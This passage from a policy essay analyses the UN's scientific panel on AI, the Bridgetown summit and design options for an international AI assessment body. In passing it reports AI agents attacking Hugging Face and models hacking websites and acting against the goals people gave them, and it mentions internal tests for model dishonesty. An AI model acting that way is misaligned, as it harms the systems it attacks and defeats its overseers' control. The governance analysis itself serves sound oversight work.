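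In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Bengio signed as an individual, since the panel he co-chairs could not have issued a policy demand. The letter is closer than any panel report to what Haas expected of an epistemic community, because its signatories used their expertise to pursue a common aim. It also shows that the network behind the panel, much like Crane's invisible college, is larger than the panel itself.

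Some officials disagreed that new rules were needed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, had said a few days earlier that the bloc's existing AI law was enough to deal with rogue systems. The European Union accepts that the risk exists but sees little need for further regulation at home, while the American government prefers voluntary promises. A better account of how the agents reached Hugging Face would not settle this policy disagreement.

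### The Bridgetown summit

On 20 November the panel published another thematic brief, on how countries can build up their ability to use AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the panel's advice that countries can benefit without developing the most advanced models, and that tests written with native speakers let them check how well a system works in their own languages. Three days later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

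At the close, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that small countries should be able to switch off the AI systems they buy, and that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

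The hosts' final statement was an appeal rather than an agreement. It supported a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with a target of about three billion dollars in initial pledges, but named no donors. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. France was promoting a separate initiative, the Paris Call for AI Security. President Emmanuel Macron said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Macron thought companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. This requirement would give governments leverage that neither the panel nor the summit can provide.

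### Have the two groups influenced divided governments?

Governments paid more attention to AI in 2026. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned it at the General Assembly in September, compared with close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017 (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). The *Preliminary Report* and the Geneva dialogue came between the 2025 and 2026 meetings, and so did the attack on Hugging Face.

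When Goldberg asked what had prompted the Bridgetown summit, Gill named incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. His answer points to the attack rather than the panel. It is good evidence that the panel did not play the leading part, because Gill coordinates its secretariat and had every reason to credit it. His answer also fits Haas's expectation that officials look for experts after a shock. The panel was at least available when the shock came, and it had a brief ready for the leaders' meeting.

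Guterres's proposals in Bridgetown are the closest match in the record to the panel's findings. But he had recommended the panel's members, and his officials support its work and helped to organise the summit, so it is not surprising that the UN's leadership listens to the panel. Peter and Ernst Haas described one route to influence in which experts persuade an organisation's secretariat first and governments later. So far there is evidence only of the first step.

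No government is known to have given up a position because of either group's work. The United States opposed the panel in February and was still absent from the list of supporters in November. Most of the 117 governments that voted for it had wanted such a body since at least 2024. It would be wrong to treat the lack of change as a failure, because the record covers less than a year and Molina and Rowland waited thirteen years for the Montreal Protocol.

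A better test will be possible from May 2027, when the panel is due to present its first full report at the second Global Dialogue in New York. Researchers could record now what each government says about incident reporting and independent testing, then look for changes. Following Haas's method, they could compare the countries that were new to the subject in Geneva with those that already had their own AI safety institutes. If the newcomers adopt the panel's definitions and tests, the panel will have supplied knowledge they lacked. A change in American or Chinese policy would be stronger evidence that the panel can influence divided governments, unless it followed another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

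## Design choices for an international body that assesses advanced AI

The UN AI Panel's first members serve until early 2029, and resolution 79/325 left much of the panel's procedure open, so governments and members can still change how it works. They can learn from several older panels and from proposals published since 2023.

### Proposals since 2023

Before any global body assessed AI, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four institutions. One would assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Another would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they did. A third would give poorer countries access to AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. The group, which included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, thought the assessment body might fail to build a scientific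 consensus, especially if it aimed for broad political representation, and that less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

A year later the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held a workshop on the subject with researchers from Oxford. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) then argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could be fast, rigorous, inclusive and politically accepted at once. They recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years with governments closely involved, and independent scientists at another organisation would write a yearly one on advanced AI. They considered the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as hosts for the yearly report, but none did well on all of their criteria.

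*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, United Nations University, 2025) compares older panels and advises new ones to stay independent while addressing the decisions officials face. Oweke's narrower article for the Council on Foreign Relations examines what the UN AI Panel's founders left out, such as rules on conflicts of interest and on how members reach decisions.

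| Proposal | Governments' role | Cycle | Link to rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Kept at a distance from the experts | Not specified | A separate organisation sets standards |
| Pouget and colleagues, UN report | Help to write and approve it | Several years | None |
| Pouget and colleagues, independent report | Might endorse the questions | At least yearly | None |
| Velasco and colleagues | Use the findings without directing them | Faster than older panels | Assessment kept apart from regulation |

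Some of this advice is now out of date. Two international groups now assess AI, though governments have not created the standards organisation that Ho and colleagues described. The UN has also set up a yearly panel of independent scientists, which is nearly the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues wanted. They had warned that such a panel might dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

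The dilution has not happened so far, since the panel wrote at length about AI agents and loss of control. The effect on legitimacy is harder to judge, because the United States voted against the panel but has also left the IPCC, where it had a say over the text. The independent yearly report also exists, as the International AI Safety Report, but it still relies on British support staff and has no permanent international home.

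### Who selects the experts

A government is more likely to listen to an expert it has chosen, but it may choose someone who will defend its policy. The International Whaling Commission let member governments send any scientists they liked, and by the 1980s those scientists mostly sided with their governments. The International Commission on Radiological Protection chooses its own members, which protects it from government influence, but critics ask who gave it authority. The IPCC takes nominations from governments and lets a bureau of scientists choose among them.

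The UN held an open call for members of its AI panel. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the General Assembly appointed 40 of them. The selection took account of governments' nominations, and no country could have more than two members, according to the panel's FAQ. Each member promised not to take instructions from any government. This procedure keeps out national delegates, but it gives one official, the Secretary-General, a great deal of influence, and a government that distrusts the UN has little reason to trust his list.

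Letting governments nominate members would probably be riskier for an AI panel than for a climate panel. Ho and colleagues point out that the robust discipline of climate science helps protect the IPCC from political interests, and that an AI panel would lack this protection. Because AI has fewer accepted standards, governments that disagree could easily each find a qualified scientist to support their position.

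The UN's criteria cover expertise, discipline, region and gender, but not what candidates believe about AI. A panel could meet them all and still consist almost entirely of people who think catastrophe is unlikely, or of people who think it is close. A selection committee could guard against this by reading candidates' published work and choosing members from each of the main schools of thought. Agreement would take longer, but either side would find it harder to dismiss a statement signed by people known to disagree with each other.

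### Whether governments approve the text

Pouget and colleagues favoured government approval on the climate panel's model because officials who negotiate a text together get to know one another and may become more willing to act. The authors accepted that approval would slow the report and could weaken it, particularly where scientists estimate how likely future events are. This is a serious drawback for AI, because many of the disputes that matter most to governments are about systems nobody has built yet.

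UNSCEAR, the UN committee on radiation, offers a middle course. Governments supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids discussing economic benefits, and only 31 countries belong to it. These differences are good reasons to expect more argument over an AI report, and also reasons not to give every government a veto over it.

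A week after the UN AI Panel published its *Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that they could not tell whether governments would be able to filter the panel's work. The FAQ states that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Staff of the United Nations University help with drafting, but they answer to the panel on content. Officials therefore cannot change the text, but they also have no need to study it before it is published.

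If governments are divided, a consensus rule lets the most reluctant one hold up the rest, as the dispute over the IPCC's timetable has shown. A comment period without a veto would avoid this. Governments would send written objections, the panel would publish them with its answers, and the Assembly could vote to take note of the result. A hostile government could still reject the report, but other countries could see whether its objections were sound.

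### Broad or narrow scope

The Safety Report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. A narrow scope lets a small group of specialists work quickly and in depth, and gives governments less to fight over. But a narrow scope can also alienate countries with other priorities. The 2024 interim version left out tools such as facial recognition, which were already affecting people's lives, and Ireland's representative recorded a dissent, calling the general tone “excessively negative”.

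A broad report gives more countries a reason to read it. A government that worries about access to computing power may take little interest in loss of control, and vice versa. But a broader report has less room for each subject. The UN AI Panel covered seven subject areas in fewer than 50 pages before its references, and a health ministry or a safety institute would need far more detail on its own subject.

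Pouget and colleagues suggested that the UN concentrate on the issues that most need international coordination and divide the work among groups. If each group could publish separately, a dispute between governments over employment would not delay a finding about cyberattacks. Leaving a subject out, as the UN did with military AI, may be necessary to create a panel at all.

### How often the body should report

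Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, that the "task complexity" of AI was doubling every four to seven months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) made a narrower claim, that according to one study, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can accomplish, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling at that rate. The panel itself uses the word "complexity" in the caption to a chart of these data, but nobody has shown that AI's ability at every kind of work doubles this fast.

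According to the chart, the length of the tasks doubled every 6.6 months at first and has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024. If the doubling time stays at *D* months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in *T* months. The intervals below are from Oweke, for the UN AI Panel (one year), the biodiversity panel (three years) and the climate panel (six to seven years).

| Interval | Doublings, one every 7 months | Doublings, one every 4 months | Growth in task length |
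|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.7 | 3 | 3.3 to 8 times |
| 3 years | 5.1 | 9 | 35 to 512 times |
| 6 years | 10.3 | 18 | about 1,250 to 262,000 times |
| 7 years | 12 | 21 | about 4,100 to 2.1 million times |

Suppose that when a report appears, the best system can complete a task that takes a person one hour. A year later, the best system could complete tasks that take three to eight hours. After three years, it could complete tasks that take between most of a working week and about three months of full-time work. After six years at the faster of these rates, it could complete a task that would take one person about 130 years, which no evaluator could test.

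All of this assumes that the trend holds, and the six-year figures give good reason to doubt that it can hold that long. Shortages of chips, power or data might slow it, while AI that does AI research might speed it up. The one-year figures require the trend to hold for much less time. They suggest that even a yearly report will be noticeably out of date before the next one arrives. If its authors stop collecting evidence three months before publication, that evidence will be 15 months old by the end of the year, and task length will have grown by a factor of about 4 to 13. For a brief that appears two months after an event, the growth would be only 20 to 40 per cent.

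Faster reporting leaves less time for review, and evidence on some subjects changes more slowly than evidence on software tasks. Studies of how AI affects children or wages take years, so a yearly chapter on them might change little between editions. UNEP's International Resource Panel, which Velasco and colleagues describe, produces reports on schedules ranging from less than a year to four years. An AI panel could likewise update its account of capabilities every few months and its account of employment effects every two or three years.

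Governments that disagree with each other may also manipulate the timetable to gain an advantage. Fixed dates, such as those for the ozone treaty's reviews or the yearly deadline in resolution 79/325, make this harder.

### Access to unpublished company evidence

A panel that relies on published work lets readers check its sources, but it misses much of what companies know about their newest systems. Outside researchers cannot always find this out themselves. The UN AI Panel explains that some tests look for signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, and that testers can run them on a private model only if its developer gives them deeper access.

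Companies could share evidence voluntarily, as industry reviewers do to some extent when they correct the Safety Report. This is quick and needs no new law. But each company decides what to reveal, and is likely to share more of the results that make it look careful.

Pouget and colleagues proposed that companies give test results, usage figures and records of a system's effects to trusted intermediaries, which would combine or anonymise the data before passing them on. Governments could encourage honesty by requiring reports and protecting companies from some of the legal consequences of what they disclose. Safety institutes could serve as the intermediaries, though a company may be more guarded with an institute that also has regulatory powers.

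Readers would have to trust the intermediary because they could not see the original data, just as outside scientists could not see all the facts behind the 1946 plan for atomic energy. An AI panel could limit this problem by marking every finding that depends on confidential evidence and asking two members who disagree about the subject to inspect the data.

A treaty that gave the panel a legal right to company records would provide the best evidence, but the United States would be unlikely to sign it. Intermediaries, such as national institutes, are more realistic, but Chinese and American officials may doubt each other's summaries of their own countries' data. Institutes in both countries could begin by running the same tests on models that anyone can download and comparing results, much as seismologists from rival countries tried out their data exchange long before the test-ban treaty.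 The results would reveal little about private models, but they would show whether the two sides can measure the same thing and get the same answer.

### Conflicts of interest

Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would be simple, but an assessment body would lose their knowledge. The ozone treaty's technology panel recruited from industry. The UN AI Panel also admits company employees and, according to its FAQ, requires all members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict.

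Disclosure to the UN alone does not help readers much. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations from individual members. The panel had named its donors but had not disclosed how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, and asked for itemised disclosure. In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. One outlet's allegation does not show that anybody changed a finding, but the panel could have answered it more easily if the declarations had already been public.

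Members who work for a company could help correct facts about its systems but take no part in drawing the conclusions. The panel would also need a rule for less direct interests, such as research grants, shares or a laboratory's free access to a company's models. Industry pays for so much AI research that excluding everyone with such a link might leave few technical experts. Publishing the links and limiting what each person may work on would be more practical.

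Funding for the panel itself raises a similar problem. Resolution 79/325 told Secretary-General Guterres to support it “within existing resources”. At a press conference, a journalist objected that no such resources existed and that the UN expected to run out of money in July. Guterres said he had no doubt he would find funding, and the panel came to depend on a few donors. UNSCEAR draws on the UN's regular budget, which gives it stability. The biodiversity panel uses a trust fund and has to keep raising money, which Velasco and colleagues warn may influence its priorities.

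Funding an AI panel from the regular budget would not free it from political pressure, because the United States owes the largest share of that budget. If the panel instead relied on many small donors, published what each gave, and allowed them no say over the subjects it assessed, any one donor could do less damage by leaving.

### Dissent and the danger of an early consensus

Soon after the Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, attacked the idea of an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in Forbes' *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The institute repeated complaints that the IPCC pushes scientists towards consensus, marginalises sceptics and lets governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It also feared that companies might one day need an AI panel's approval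 before selling new models. The UN AI Panel has no such power, but the complaint about consensus deserves an answer.

Premature consensus is a particular risk in a young field. Velasco and colleagues draw on Kuhn's account of science, in which theories compete before scientists agree on ground rules, and write that experts still have no consensus on what AI is or what effect it can have. If an official panel settles on one view too soon, researchers and funders may stop looking at others, and governments may write laws around a mistake. The consultants' shared mistake about denaturing in 1946 shows how much can depend on agreement among experts.

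The UN's scientific panel defines AI systems as machine systems that broadly "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this leaves out the people who design and train them, and expects policies that follow the definition to overlook those people too. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. A reader of the whole report would therefore get a fuller picture, but legislators often copy definitions without the surrounding text.

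Defenders of a panel can point out that governments will consult experts anyway. Without a public assessment, each government can rely on advisers without disclosing their names or reasoning, which is hardly better for dissenters. Ho and colleagues add that some dangers may require countries to act together before any harm occurs, and that disagreement among experts makes such cooperation harder. An annual report also gives members a regular chance to correct themselves.

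The evidence from climate science only partly supports the institute, which accused the IPCC of exaggerating the danger. Pouget and colleagues note that other critics say political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. The institute and these critics may have noticed the same weakness, which is that people who must agree on one text tend to drop the highest and lowest estimates. With AI, experts disagree most about those estimates.

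The second report helps less than it could because Bengio leads both groups. A rival team with a different chair could assess the most disputed questions using the same evidence. Where the two teams agreed, governments could be more confident that the chair's views had not decided the result.

The most useful reform within a single panel would be to report disagreement precisely. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN AI Panel's general disclaimer obscures its members' disputes. Advisers to the interim Safety Report could publish a dissent, and Ireland's adviser did. The UN panel could go further by reporting how many members rejected an important finding, along with their reasons and evidence. It could also state what observation would change the majority's mind about each major conclusion.

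If the body publishes dissents, a government that dislikes a finding will quote whichever expert rejected it, and may pressure its own nationals to object. Publishing the vote count would make this less effective, since an official who quotes one dissenter would have to explain away the other 39 members. Members should also be able to vote anonymously, because some have governments or employers that might punish an unwelcome opinion. Those who wanted to explain a dissent could still sign it.

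### Assessment, rules and inspection

The UN AI Panel reports to a dialogue that cannot make binding rules. Some people want a stronger body modelled on the IAEA, with inspectors who would visit data centres. Ho and colleagues also describe a range of milder arrangements. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement. Or an organisation could check whether each country has adopted and enforced proper regulations, roughly as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Countries can keep out flights from places without ICAO certification, and Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might restrict AI imports in the same way.

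Putting assessment and inspection in one organisation would have advantages. Few people can test advanced AI well, and a single employer could use them for both jobs. Inspectors would see new systems early and tell the assessors what to study. The assessors would tell the inspectors when a threshold was out of date. Thresholds go out of date quickly because last year's most advanced model may now be widely available. Oppenheimer and his colleagues argued similarly in 1946 that the body controlling atomic energy should do its own research on explosives.

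The main argument against giving the body enforcement powers is that if an assessment could trigger an inspection or a ban, governments would fight over its wording and over the choice of scientists. Companies would hesitate to share embarrassing results with an organisation that might punish them. A quarrel about access to one data centre could also stop work on unrelated subjects, such as translation errors in hospitals.

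Assessment and inspection also need different members. An assessment gains from including every country, while inspections could start with the few that host the leading companies. Ho and colleagues expected that smaller groups might have to deal with urgent risks first. If one organisation did both tasks, either the small group would have to wait for the other countries or most countries would have no part in the assessment.

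The nuclear precedent is less clear than proposals for an "IAEA for AI" imply. Velasco and colleagues emphasise that UNSCEAR assesses radiation while the IAEA uses its findings to set standards, and credit this separation with keeping the science trusted during the Cold War. But UNSCEAR studies what radiation does to people, not how a country might hide a bomb programme. For the latter, the IAEA relies on its own technical staff, who also help to decide what inspectors should look for. The precedent therefore supports keeping broad scientific assessment separate from the inspection agency, while letting that agency do the narrower research its inspectors need.

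Governments that cannot agree on inspections can still continue the assessment and have engineers work out how to measure what a data centre is doing. Inspectors could later send the assessors combined results without naming companies. The risk of separating assessment from inspection is that nobody acts on the reports. Governments could reduce that risk, without giving the scientists power over the rules, by setting a fixed date to review their rules after each major report, as in the ozone treaty.
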